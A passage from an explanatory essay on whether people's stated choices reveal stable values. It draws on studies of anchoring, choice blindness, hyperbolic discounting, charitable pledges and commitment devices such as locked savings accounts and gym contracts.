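In both studies, people changed their answers mostly when the choice was close. Someone who is indifferent between two patients can pick a different one each day without any change of values. If Anna would die to save a thousand strangers but not two, and her switching point is near ten, she may waver on ten for years while her values stay the same. The interviewer could learn roughly where she switches by asking about different numbers.

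### A number that Anna never had

Asking about different numbers assumes that there is a point where Anna switches. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) found that people can give orderly answers of this kind even when an irrelevant number has determined where they start. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then gave the most they would pay for each product, knowing that they might really have to buy something at that price. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet the students ranked products consistently, with over 95% valuing the keyboard more than a cordless trackball.

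Students may not know what keyboards usually cost, so the researchers also tested an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. After hearing it for 30 seconds, 132 people named the payment they would need to hear it again. Those who had first answered a hypothetical question about whether they would listen again for 10 cents asked for 40 cents on average, while those whose question mentioned 50 cents asked for 60. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer, and the gap between them didn't close over nine rounds. In another experiment, people considered 10, 50 and 90 cents in ascending or descending order. Everyone had seen all three amounts by the end, but those who began with 90 cents still asked for more than those who began with 10.

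Ariely and colleagues conclude that an arbitrary first answer can become a precedent for later ones. Someone who remembers their earlier choices and tries to be consistent with them could pass the economists' tests of rationality without having started with any preference. An interviewer might first ask Anna whether she would die for a thousand strangers, then ask for the smallest number she would die for. Her answer might be higher than if the first question had been about five strangers, and she might repeat it every year afterward.

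The starting number made no detectable difference, though, when people ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test. This suggests that people know roughly what they like and dislike but don't know how to put a figure on it. Anna could likewise be quite sure that she cares about strangers but have no idea how many of them her life is worth.

Preferences can also become more settled with practice. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) report experiments with annoying sounds in which people's preferences became more stable as they made repeated choices, and settled fastest when they had to make real trade-offs, such as putting up with a louder sound for a larger reward. Hoeffler and Ariely think people construct their preferences when a subject is new to them and rely on more stable ones later. If so, an interviewer who asks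 Anna the same question ten times may help create the stability he finds. This isn't necessarily a fault, because she may be working out what she cares about, but her tenth answer would then be poor evidence of what she valued before the first.

People can even defend an answer they never gave. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to reverse two of the moral opinions people had just marked on a paper survey, then asked them to discuss their answers. Sixty-nine percent of the participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said. If Anna could be led to defend a no within minutes of saying yes, the reasons she gave for either answer would be weak evidence of what produced it.

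When researchers secretly change people's survey answers, people may accept the false answers because they trust the paper more than their memory. *Depolarizing American voters* describes two similar experiments. Participants corrected only 12% of the changes when the researchers used a paper survey and a magic trick, but 41% in a later version without the trick. One possible explanation, according to the study, is that paper forms don't normally change by themselves, so people assume they wrote what they see. People may also keep some trace of their original opinion. In an Argentine experiment, participants were less confident about the reversed answers even when they hadn't noticed the change (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*).

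### One choice affects the next

The noise calculation assumed that a mistake in one answer is unrelated to a mistake in the next. Snack choices suggest that this is often wrong. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, a recent eLife article by Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, uses data from 30 people who priced 60 snacks. They then made 210 choices between pairs, knowing that they would get to eat one of the snacks they chose. They picked the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time. Sixty of the pairs appeared twice, and people were more likely to repeat their choice if the two appearances were close together.

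Zylberberg and colleagues predicted the choices better when they assumed that each choice raised the chosen snack's value to the person and lowered the rejected one's, by about 18 cents on a scale up to $3. But the original prices might simply have been inaccurate, and the choices might have revealed the true ones. To test that, they ran the same calculation backwards, from the last choice to the first. If the true values were fixed, the order shouldn't matter, but the calculation predicted the choices better forwards, both in this data and in a second set. In a third set, where people alternated between picking the snack they liked more and the one they liked less, the order made no significant difference.

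The choice itself may not have caused the change. Someone who notices in one round that they want something salty will probably still want it a few rounds later, and the researchers showed that a model with lingering states of this kind can produce the same pattern. Agreement then falls as the gap between answers grows, as it does under drift, but this happens within a single session because a passing appetite fades. Anna's answers on the evening of the rescue film could depend on each other in the same way, so five yeses that evening might be little better as evidence of her stable values than one.

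### What a second yes adds

Even so, people's general moral outlook is fairly steady. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong collected earlier studies in which people took the same moral questionnaire or interview twice, and the correlations between the two scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.82, where 1 would mean a perfect match. One of these studies averaged each person's answers to five dilemmas and found a correlation of 0.66 after at least eight days. So someone who is more willing than most to sacrifice one person for many this week will probably still be more willing next week, even if they reverse a particular judgment. Averaging helps because a mood or misreading that affects one answer may not affect the others. But Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's own study and the kidney studies followed people for only about two weeks, which is too short to detect a change like the Russian's.

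Asking the same question several times can also reduce noise. If Anna is right 90% of the time and her mistakes are independent, the majority of three answers will be right 97% of the time. Repetition can't correct a mistake that she makes every time for the same reason.

In the invented population, one yes raised the probability that Anna puts ten strangers first from 20% to 27%. If every answer were independent, a second yes would raise it to 36%, and ten in a row would raise it to about 94%. But if people without the value say yes because they like to seem generous, they will probably say yes all ten times. If everyone repeats their first answer, the probability stays at 27% however often the interviewer asks.

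People could repeat an answer just because they remember it, or because they want to seem consistent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite research in which people saw leaders who abandoned a moral position as hypocritical, so Anna may feel that going back on her yes would look worse than never having said it. The interviewer could make it harder for her to repeat her old answer from memory by changing the wording, hiding the question among others and waiting a year, but she would still know which answer sounds better.

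## Time-inconsistent choice

A person's answer can also differ from their later choice because the outcome has come closer. Suppose Anna agrees in March to help at a food bank on the first Saturday in June, but stays in bed when the day comes. If she has learned nothing relevant since March, her choice is time-inconsistent. Economists usually explain such choices by discounting, which means giving costs and benefits less weight the further away they are. If this explanation is right, Anna may care about hungry people as much in June as she did in March.

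### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

Under exponential discounting, something t days away has weight γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, tomorrow counts 0.9 as much as today and the day after counts 0.81. Each extra day reduces the weight by 10%.

Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t days away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. If k is 1, rewards today, tomorrow and the day after have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The first day of waiting halves the weight, but extending the wait from 10 days to 11 lowers it only from 1/11 to 1/12, or by about 8%.

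Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, mention that many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but a month later would rather take the $100 immediately. Hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by 1 + k times the delay in days, produces this reversal. With k = 1, the $110 is initially worth 110/32, or 3.44, and the $100 is worth 100/31, or 3.23. Thirty days later, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 55. An exponential discounter with a daily discount factor of γ compares 100 with 110γ on both occasions, so her preference stays the same.

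In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) proved that exponential discounting is the only kind that guarantees people will keep to their plans. To keep to a plan made in 1956 for dividing their spending between 1957 and 1958, someone must give those two years the same relative weight in 1956 as they will in 1957. The weight must therefore fall by the same proportion with every year of distance, as it does with γᵗ.

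Strotz assumed that the discount depends on how far away a date is, not on the calendar date. Someone who looks forward to champagne on 26 September because it is her birthday values the date itself, so she will not change her mind as it approaches. Lattimore and Hutter dropped this assumption and let the discount change with age. They proved that plans stay consistent if the relative weights of any two future dates never change. Someone who cares equally about every day until her eightieth birthday, and not at all about later days, is therefore consistent without discounting exponentially.

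By contrast, someone who each day cares only about that day and the next can be very inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter give an abstract example, restated here in terms of a donor. Suppose her money would do 1/2 a unit of good if she gave it today, 2/3 if she gave it tomorrow, 3/4 the day after, and so on. Today she prefers to give tomorrow. Tomorrow she will compare 2/3 with 3/4 and put it off again. She never gives anything, although every day she would rather give than not. An observer who relied on her choices alone might conclude that she did not care about doing good.

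### Joining a gym

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Paying the fee has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits has a reward of 30. These come one step after another, and the discount is 1/(1 + t). In advance, joining and exercising is worth

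−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1.

Going home without joining is worth 0, and joining but not exercising is worth −1, so the best plan is to join and exercise. But once she has paid, exercising is the next step and the benefits come one step later, so exercising is now worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is less than the 0 she gets from going home.

This cannot happen with exponential discounting. In advance, the plan would be worth −1 + γ(−16 + 30γ), where the part in brackets is what exercising will be worth once she has paid. If that part is negative, the whole plan is too, and she would not join.

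Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways in which a person with changing preferences might act:

- A resolute person keeps to the plan that was best at the start. She joins and exercises.
- A naive person always takes the first step of whatever plan looks best now, without noticing that she may abandon it. She joins and then goes home.
- A sophisticated person predicts what she will do later and chooses the best first step given that prediction. She sees that she would not exercise, so she does not join.

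All three have the same rewards and the same discount function. An observer might think that the first loves fitness, the second wastes money and the third has no interest in exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that under exponential discounting the three would act alike, so a learner that assumes exponential discounting has no reason to ask which kind of person it is watching. (They also prove limits on what a learner can infer from people like this.)

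The three would also give different answers to the question "Would you exercise if you joined?" The naive person would sincerely say yes, but would be wrong. The sophisticated one would correctly say no, but her answer is a poor guide to what she wants in advance, because if asked what she now wants herself to do after joining, she would say exercise.

The resolute person does best by the initial standard, with a plan worth 1 while the others get 0 and −1. But when the time comes to exercise, she does something that she then considers worse than going home, and Strotz thought it irrational to follow a plan only because it used to be the best one. He advised people who foresee the problem either to bind themselves in advance or to choose the best plan that they would actually follow.

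### A gift in ten days

The same arithmetic applies to generosity. Suppose a gift would cost Anna 8 on the day she makes it and do good worth 12 to her one day later. She discounts by 1/(1 + t), with t in days. Ten days ahead, she values the cost at 8/11, or about 0.73, and the good at 12/12, or 1, so she means to give. On the day itself, she values the cost at 8 and the good at 12/2, or 6, so she keeps the money.

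With one day to go, both sides are worth 4 and she would be undecided. Any earlier than that, she would sincerely say that she intended to give. Only the time remaining changes, while the 8, the 12 and the way she discounts stay the same.

Anna's ranking of this gift is still not a stable value, because it reversed without her learning anything, but how much she cares about the cost and the good is stable. That might satisfy an interviewer who wants to know whether she cares about other people, but it would not satisfy a charity that is counting on the money. The example also doesn't show why the good is worth 12 to her. She could value the recipient's relief or the pleasure of being thanked.

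The reversal depends on the cost coming before the good. If both came on the same day, discounting would reduce both by the same proportion, and Anna would give however far away that day was. Discounting therefore doesn't imply that people are always more generous about the distant future.

### Students choosing between $100 now and more next week

Researchers often test for time-inconsistency by asking people two questions on the same day, such as whether they would rather have $100 now or $105 in a week, and whether they would rather have $100 in four weeks or $105 in five. If someone takes the money now but would wait the extra week in the distant case, researchers tend to expect that they will break their plans. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, points out that this expectation needs a further assumption, and separates three properties:

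- Stationarity: on any given day, a person's choice between two payments depends on the amounts and on the time between them, but not on how far away they both are.
- Time invariance: a person makes the same choice today between "now" and "in a week" as they will make in a month's time between "now" and "in a week".
- Time consistency: a person ranks two payments on fixed dates the same way whenever they are asked.

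Any two of time consistency, time invariance and stationarity imply the third. Suppose Anna would rather have $105 in five weeks than $100 in four. If she is time consistent, she will still prefer to wait when the four weeks are up. If she is also time invariant, she would make the same choice today between $100 now and $105 in a week, so her choices are stationary. But if her impatience changes from month to month, asking her both questions on one day won't reveal whether she will keep to her plans.

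Halevy tested all three properties with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. In the first week, each student chose between $100 at once and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, then between the same amounts in four and five weeks. Four weeks later they chose again between payment that day and payment the following week. The experimenters paid some of the students according to these choices. The 117 students in the main analysis divided as follows:

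| Time consistent | Stationary | Time invariant | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 35% |
| Yes | No | No | 13% |
| No | Yes | No | 21% |
| No | No | Yes | 10% |
| No | No | No | 21% |

About 48% of the students were time consistent, or 60% if we ignore differences of a single dollar. Of the 61 who were inconsistent, 25 had given stationary answers, so the usual test would have missed them. It would also have wrongly classified as inconsistent the 15 students who were consistent but whose answers were not stationary.

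Anna's behaviour in the gift example belongs in the fourth row because she applies the same hyperbolic rule every day, which makes her break her plan. Only 12 students were in that row, and just three of them showed the greater impatience about immediate payments that hyperbolic discounting predicts. In a version where another 59 students did not know in advance that they would choose again, the figure was five.

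Many of the other inconsistent students may simply have needed cash. Thirty-seven students in the main experiment were less patient on the day than they had planned to be. Of these, 18 had refused to wait for any amount on at least one of the two occasions when $100 was available at once. Someone who can't pay their phone bill has a good reason to take $100 now. Halevy suggests that some students who were consistent but not stationary may not have trusted the experimenters to pay later. A student might think that the money is safer today than next week, but that if the experimenters are still paying in four weeks, they will probably pay in five. Noise may also explain some of the differences, since a student whose answers varied by a few dollars would count as inconsistent.

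These results show that a broken plan has many possible causes. Casari and Dragone (2015), in *Choice reversal without temptation*, also followed people's plans over several dates and found widespread reversals that neither exponential nor hyperbolic discounting could explain. But the results about money don't show that people rarely discount hyperbolically, because a student who receives $100 on Monday need not spend it that day. People might be patient about money and still put off exercise or an unpleasant favour.

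### Saying yes now and paying later

Anna's question is more like a real gift than a payment to oneself. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021), in *Time inconsistent charitable giving*, asked students in San Diego to give $5 of their participation fee to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. When the money would go to the charity immediately, 31% agreed. In another group, the decision was just as final but the money would go a week later, and 45% agreed.

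We would expect this if giving hurts at once and does good later. But both groups decided on the same day, so in Halevy's terms the comparison tests stationarity. In a second experiment, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia asked the same people twice about the same gift, first a week ahead and then on the day. One of the two answers, chosen at random, would count. Of the 163 people who came back, 25% said yes both times and 38% said no both times. Another 23% said yes in advance and no on the day, while 14% did the reverse.

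Total agreement fell only from 48% to 39%, but 37% of people changed their answers, with 23% switching away from agreement and 14% switching to it. If noise were the only cause, about as many people should have switched in each direction. The difference was only marginally significant, but it became clearer when the researchers added data from a repeat of the experiment.

Andreoni and Serra-Garcia offer an explanation that does not require time-inconsistent preferences, although they accept that a special preference for the present could also play a part. They argue that someone who agrees to give later starts enjoying the credit immediately, if only in the eyes of the experimenter, but pays later, while someone who gives on the spot has to pay right away. A person could therefore knowingly agree to give next week but refuse to give today.

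To test this, the researchers told the roughly 20 other people in the room about some of the decisions. The results only partly fit their account. When the others heard each person's advance answer and the probability that person had chosen for it to count, advance agreement rose by 15 percentage points. When the others heard only the advance answer, advance agreement did not rise, but agreement on the day, which they would not hear about, fell by 14 points. The fall suggests that people gave less when nobody else would know, but a simple wish to look generous should also have raised advance agreement, since those answers were public.

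The evidence also conflicts on whether delay makes people more generous. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia cite two studies in which people dividing money with someone else kept more for themselves when the payments were delayed, and one in which people dividing work were more generous when it was delayed.

In those experiments the advance answer could be binding, but *The Pledging Puzzle* (Andreoni and Serra-Garcia, 2021) describes one where it was not. People could say that they would like to donate $5 the following week, knowing that someone would ask them again then for a final decision. Such a pledge is close to a hypothetical choice, because the person can still say no without paying anything.

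Of the people who could only pledge to give later or refuse, 66% pledged, compared with the 31% who gave when they could only give immediately or refuse. A week later, 47% of the pledgers who had received no further message backed out. About 35% of those offered the pledge ended up giving, only slightly more than when people had to give immediately or refuse.

A third group could give at once, pledge or refuse. In this group, 21% gave at once and 48% pledged, and 71% of the pledgers who heard nothing more backed out. The people who were surest about giving had probably done so at once, so those who pledged were less sure. An interviewer therefore needs to consider what other answers were available when interpreting a yes. A pledge from someone who has just turned down the chance to give at once is weaker evidence of generosity than a pledge from someone who never had that chance.

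Naive hyperbolic discounting could explain these broken pledges, since a naive person sincerely means to give but no longer wants to when the day comes. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia prefer the explanation that pledging let people put off the awkwardness of saying no, in which case the pledges may never have been sincere. Under either explanation, the person says yes in the first week and no in the second.

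In the third group, thanking people by email within hours of their pledge reduced the share who backed out from 71% to 48%, a borderline significant difference. People who received the email also reported feeling more pressure to donate. So even a pledge that someone keeps may be weak evidence of how much they care about poor households.

### Revisions that break no rule

So far, we have called people inconsistent if they changed their plan without learning anything relevant in between. An experimenter can rarely be sure that they learned nothing, because people at least find out how hungry, busy or tired they are on the day. Strack and Taubinsky (2026) show in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* that once we allow for this, most changes of plan do not prove inconsistency.

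In a well-known experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, people chose a snack a week ahead and then had a surprise chance to change their minds. About 50% chose a healthy snack in advance, but only about 20% did so on the day. The difference may be due to temptation, but it could also arise because people don't know in advance how they will feel. Suppose that on any given day a person has an 80% chance of liking the unhealthy snack better by 1 unit, and a 20% chance of feeling so overfed that they like the healthy one better by 5. The healthy snack is better on average, because 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2, so someone who doesn't know how they will feel should choose it in advance.

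Now suppose that 38% of people don't know in advance how they will feel and the other 62% do. When choosing in advance, all of the first group and a fifth of the second choose the healthy snack, which is about 50% of people overall. On the day, everyone knows how they feel, and 20% choose it. About 30% of people have switched to the unhealthy snack and none have switched the other way, even though nobody has been inconsistent.

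The explanation works because choices show which snack a person prefers, but not how strongly. Someone defending the person's consistency can therefore suppose that the rare days matter a great deal. Strack and Taubinsky's main result establishes when this defence fails for options that lie along a line, such as amounts of money to give, if preferences on the day are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when each person has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. If Anna's favourite gift is £5, she prefers £7 to £10 and £3 to nothing. An observer who knows Anna's full ranking in advance and how often she has each ranking on the day can reject time consistency only if she ranks some pair of options one way in advance and always the other way on the day.

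For example, suppose Anna plans to give £5 rather than nothing. When the time comes, she would rather give nothing on 99 days out of 100 and £5 on the other day. This does not prove she is inconsistent. If giving nothing is better by 1 on the 99 days and giving £5 is better by 100 on the other day, giving £5 is better on average by 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 1 = 0.01. Her plan would be indefensible only if she preferred to give nothing on all 100 days. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment of this kind that found such a complete reversal.

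The theorem proves only that the choices themselves cannot rule out such preferences, not that anyone has them. Some evidence suggests that passing circumstances matter a lot. Strack and Taubinsky cite a study of food choices that twice measured how far people switched towards unhealthy food. The correlation between the two measurements was only 0.2 to 0.33, so lasting differences between people explained no more than about 11% of the variation. In the second giving experiment, however, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia asked people whether they had resolved any uncertainty between the two weeks, and found no sign that this explained their choices.

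Assumptions about what people learn also affect estimates of how inconsistent they are. Economists often measure this inconsistency with β, a number that multiplies the weight people give to everything later than today. A β of 1 means no special preference for the present, and a lower β means a stronger preference for it. Strack and Taubinsky constructed data in which people plan to do half of a task in the first period but on average do only 45%. The same data gave values of β from 0.15 to more than 8, depending on what they assumed about when people learn how hard the work will be and about how quickly extra work becomes unpleasant.

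An experimenter can avoid this problem by measuring how strong the preferences are, which Strack and Taubinsky call "pricing out" the alternatives. The experimenter asks which snack people want and how much money they would give up at a later date to get it. A consistent person's price in advance should equal the average of their prices on the day. Suppose someone would pay $1 in advance to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, they would pay $1 for the unhealthy snack 80% of the time and $5 for the healthy one 20% of the time. Their average price for the healthy snack is then 0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1 = $0.20. Since this is less than $1, the person is inconsistent. Rare days when they strongly prefer the healthy snack can't explain the difference, because the $5 already includes how much those days matter.

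This works only if the money is worth the same to the person in advance and on the day, whatever their mood. That assumption is reasonable for a few dollars due in several weeks, but less reasonable for large sums or for students who might run short of cash in the meantime, as some of Halevy's subjects may have.

### A distant answer and a near choice

Discounting may also explain the transplant case. multifoliaterose thought either that his values would be different in hospital or that fear would make him lose sight of them. But perhaps only the timing would change. While he is healthy, both the extra years of life and the good that the money could do for others are far in the future. In hospital, the relief of being offered a heart is immediate, while the good done for others is still months away. He could change his mind even if he cared about his own life and about others exactly as much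 as before. This doesn't settle which choice a helpful friend should respect, since the same values and the same discounting produce both choices.

It is less clear that discounting would affect Anna's choice about the ten strangers. If she dies to save them, she loses her remaining years from the same moment they gain theirs, so the loss and the gain get closer at the same rate. But the terror and pain of dying come first. They may have almost no weight when she answers at a dinner table, but on the day they could outweigh decades of other people's lives. So her yes could come from a real and lasting concern for strangers and still be a bad prediction of what she would do.

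An observer also could not use her choice to prove that she was inconsistent, because she would face it only once and nobody would know how she would have chosen in a different mood. Pricing out would not help much, because money due next month is worth little to someone who expects to be dead by then, unless she wants to leave it to her family. An experimenter could ask her to price a small risk of death, but that is a different choice.

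With smaller sacrifices, an interviewer can check whether distance in time explains the change by asking about a distant choice again. On the Saturday when Anna stays in bed, he could ask her to help at the food bank in September. If she agrees as readily as she did in March, her concern has probably not faded, and the closeness of the day kept her at home. Similarly, he could ask Parfit's Russian, now older, what he would do with a second estate that he will inherit in ten years. If he would keep that one too, his ideals have changed. But someone who merely dislikes saying no would also sign up for September, and many of the pledgers in San Diego might have agreed for that reason.

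## Commitment devices as evidence of what people value

Suppose Anna signs up for the food bank again in September. This time she also gives a friend £50 to keep if she stays in bed. The £50 is a commitment device. Her promise alone put no money at risk. Now she could lose £50, and all she gets in return is a better chance of keeping her promise.

The arrangement is also evidence of which of her two preferences she endorses. When she signs up, she wants to go, but on the morning she may prefer to sleep. If she expected to go anyway, the £50 would be pointless, and if she thought she would be right to stay in bed, it would only penalise her for a good decision. So she seems to expect that she will want to sleep, and to disapprove of that in advance. Economists have treated choices like hers as strong evidence of a conflict between present and later preferences, because someone without such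 a conflict has no reason to give up options for nothing in return.

### Choosing between menus

Gul and Pesendorfer express this inference as a preference between menus. In *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001) they imagine someone who prefers a vegetarian dish to a hamburger in the morning, but will crave the hamburger at lunchtime. Suppose she can book a restaurant that serves only the vegetarian dish, one that serves only hamburgers, or one that serves both. Her ranking of the restaurants depends on how temptation affects her:

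- If she feels no temptation, she likes the vegetarian restaurant and the mixed one equally, because she would eat the same dish in both.
- If she expects to give in, she ranks the vegetarian restaurant first and the other two equally, because she would eat a hamburger in both.
- If she expects to resist with an effort, she ranks the mixed restaurant between the other two. She would eat the dish she wants there, but the struggle would spoil her lunch.

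An observer who saw only what she ate at the mixed restaurant could not tell the first case from the third.

Gul and Pesendorfer give each dish a score u for how good she thinks it is when she can avoid temptation, and a score v for how tempting it is. At lunchtime she picks the dish with the highest u + v. A menu is worth that total minus the highest v on the menu:

U(menu) = max(u + v) − max(v).

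Suppose the vegetarian dish has a u of 10 and a v of 1, while the hamburger has a u of 4 and a v of 5. The totals are 11 and 9, so she eats the vegetarian dish when the menu offers both. The mixed menu is worth 11 − 5 = 6, the vegetarian menu 11 − 1 = 10, and the hamburger menu 9 − 5 = 4. Having to resist the hamburger therefore makes the mixed menu worth 4 less than the vegetarian menu. If the hamburger's v were 12, its total would be 16 and she would give in. The mixed menu would then be worth 16 − 12 = 4, the same as the hamburger menu.

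Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a ranking of menus fits this formula if it meets some standard conditions and a new one, set betweenness. Under this condition, combining two menus never produces a menu better than both or worse than both. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* objects that this rules out plausible kinds of temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer themselves mention that temptations might add up, so that someone might find a buffet with crisps and chocolate harder to bear than a buffet with only one of them.

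In Strotz's account, the woman prefers one thing in the morning and another at lunchtime, so removing the hamburger helps her morning self at her lunchtime self's expense. In Gul and Pesendorfer's account, her preferences never change, and she is better off without the temptation. If she always gives in, both accounts predict the same choices, so we can't tell from her booking whether the craving is a rival preference or only an obstacle to her real one. The booking shows what she ranks higher in the morning, but at lunchtime she might pay to have the hamburger back.

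The sets of options people prefer to have can also be evidence about their generosity. Anna's £50 suggests that she would rather have helping as her only option than be able to choose between helping and sleeping. Someone who avoids any situation where giving is an option may be a reluctant giver.

### Savings, cigarettes and gambles

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) tested whether people would choose to restrict access to their own savings. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a rural bank in the Philippines, then offered 710 of them a new account. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account but locked the money away until the client reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. Of those offered the account, 202 (28%) opened one.

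A year later, average savings had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to receive the offer than in a group the bank had left alone. The difference was about 80% of what people had saved at the start, but the estimate is imprecise. Bank staff had also visited a third group and encouraged them to save in ordinary accounts. The difference in average savings growth between the offer group and this third group could easily be due to chance, although people in the offer group were 6 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings by at least a fifth.

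The survey had included hypothetical choices, such as 200 pesos today or 300 in a month, and 200 in six months or 300 in seven. Women who were more impatient when the earlier payment was today than when it was months away were 16 percentage points more likely to open a locked account, a borderline significant difference. For men the difference was 5 points and could be due to chance. So answers to hypothetical choices about money may have predicted a real decision, though answers to similar questions about rice and ice cream did not.

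Some clients may have wanted to keep their money from relatives rather than from themselves. Many also gave up very little, since half of the accounts never held more than the opening deposit of 100 pesos, or $2. When 110 of the accounts reached their chosen date, the owners of 109 left the money where it was. They may still have approved of the restriction, or $2 may not have been worth a trip to the bank.

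*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes a harsher contract that the same bank offered smokers. A smoker paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test. Those who passed got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity. Of 781 smokers who received the offer, 83 (11%) signed. Before hearing about the contract, 73% of the 781 had said they wanted to stop smoking at some point, and 54% had said they would quit within six months. The survey figures imply that smokers who predicted they would quit were more likely to sign than the others (about 15% compared with about 6%), but most of them still did not sign.

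The signers deposited about 550 pesos on average, roughly what they spent on cigarettes in six months. Two thirds of them failed and lost their money, but the contract still seems to have helped. The bank gave surprise tests after a year, when no money depended on the result, and smokers who had been offered the contract were about 3 to 6 percentage points more likely to pass than those who had not. Giné and colleagues suggest that the people who failed may have underestimated their weakness, or may have known the odds and used the contract to improve them. Those who failed had made 7 deposits on average, compared with 21 for those who passed, so many probably stopped depositing once they lost their resolve.

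People's willingness to start something can also depend on whether they can commit to a plan. Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, compared traders' and experimental participants' plans with what they later did. People accepted a series of risks intending to stop if they lost and continue if they won, but they kept going when they were losing and stopped early when they were winning. More people accepted the risk when they could commit to their plan. So some who refused without that option may have been worried only about what they would do after a loss, not about the risk itself. Anna, like the sophisticated person who never joins the gym, might refuse to sign up for the food bank because she expects to let people down, and an observer would wrongly conclude that she doesn't care.

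### Contracts to go to the gym less

People may also sign contracts for reasons unrelated to self-control. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Who Chooses Commitment?* with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. One question offered a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if the member visited at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The second option can never pay more than the first, so the obvious reason to choose it is to make oneself exercise. Another offered a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if the member visited 11 times or fewer. Each choice had some chance of being carried out.

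The first contract attracted 49% of members and the second 31%. Some people may want to exercise more and others less, but nobody should want both. Yet 43% of those who chose the contract for more visits also chose the one for fewer. Out of every 100 members, the choices came to roughly this:

| | Chose "11 or fewer" | Refused "11 or fewer" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose "12 or more" | 21 | 28 | 49 |
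| Refused "12 or more" | 10 | 41 | 51 |
| Total | 31 | 69 | 100 |

If the two choices had been unrelated, about 15 people would have chosen both. Similar patterns appeared with thresholds of 8 and 16 visits.

Carrera and colleagues suggest that people make mistakes because contracts are hard to evaluate, and that those who make the most mistakes will often accept both. They also suggest that some people may like saying yes, feel that they should, or assume that a researcher wouldn't offer them something useless. Members don't seem to have confused the two contracts, because those who expected to make more visits thought they were more likely to fulfil the first and less likely to fulfil the second. Inattention doesn't explain much either, since only 3.5% failed an attention check.

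Even random mistakes can badly distort the results when few people want a contract. Suppose 5% of people want one and everybody chooses wrongly 10% of the time. Then 4.5% of people want the contract and take it, while 9.5% take it by mistake, so only about a third of the 14% who sign want it.

Overconfidence also increased demand for the contracts. Members predicted that without payment they would visit 11.5 times in four weeks, but they went 7.2 times. When the researchers told some of them that earlier participants had overestimated their visits by about one a week, the share choosing contracts for more visits fell by 8 percentage points. On the simple theory, people who learn they are weaker than they thought should want more help. Many seem to have signed because they thought they would meet the target easily, but 35% of those who took such contracts missed it.

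The contract for 12 visits made people exercise more. Those who had wanted it went 3.5 more times. The researchers also assigned it to some people who had not wanted it, and they went 4 more times. So a contract can change behaviour without being evidence of what the person wanted beforehand.

Some people may still want to restrain themselves. Carrera and colleagues also asked what people would pay for a bonus on each gym visit. Someone who expects to go 8 times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she would pay more, she presumably values the extra exercise the bonus would lead her to do. On average, people valued each additional visit they would make in the future at about $1.78. This method handles mistakes better because people can offer too little as well as too much, so the errors tend to cancel out, but only across a group. About a third of the individual estimates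 were negative, which would mean that the person wanted to exercise less, so we could learn little about Anna alone from this method.

The gym members also had only the researchers' money to lose. Carrera and colleagues list earlier studies of contracts with penalties, in which take-up averaged 47% when people risked money the researchers had given them and 22% when they risked their own. The choice of the 83 smokers to stake their savings is therefore better evidence of a wish for restraint than the gym members' choice. Offering contracts repeatedly may also improve the evidence. In one study that Carrera and colleagues cite, data-entry workers who chose contracts were more likely to be time-inconsistent, but this pattern emerged only after the workers had used the contracts for a while.

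### Good reasons to refuse

People who know their weaknesses may still refuse to bind themselves, because they can't foresee everything that might happen. Suppose Anna is considering ten Saturdays at the food bank, and expects each to do 8 units of good. On five of them, getting up will be easy. On two she will be tired, and going will do her 7 units of harm. On the other three she will be ill or have a sick child, and going will do 20 units of harm.

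When the day comes, she gives the benefit of going only 80% of its weight because it lies in the future. On tired days she compares 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 with the effort of going, which is 7, and stays in bed, although in advance she thinks she should go. Forcing herself to go every time would gain her 8 − 7 = 1 on each of the two tired days but lose her 20 − 8 = 12 on each of the three bad days, a total gain of 2 and a total loss of 36.

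A fine would be less strict, because she could pay it on the bad days and stay at home. It would have to be at least 0.75 to get her up on the tired days, since 0.8 × (8 + 0.75) = 7. But she would then pay at least 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 on the bad days to gain 2 on the tired ones. So she should refuse both arrangements, even though she correctly predicts that she will stay at home on the tired days without them.

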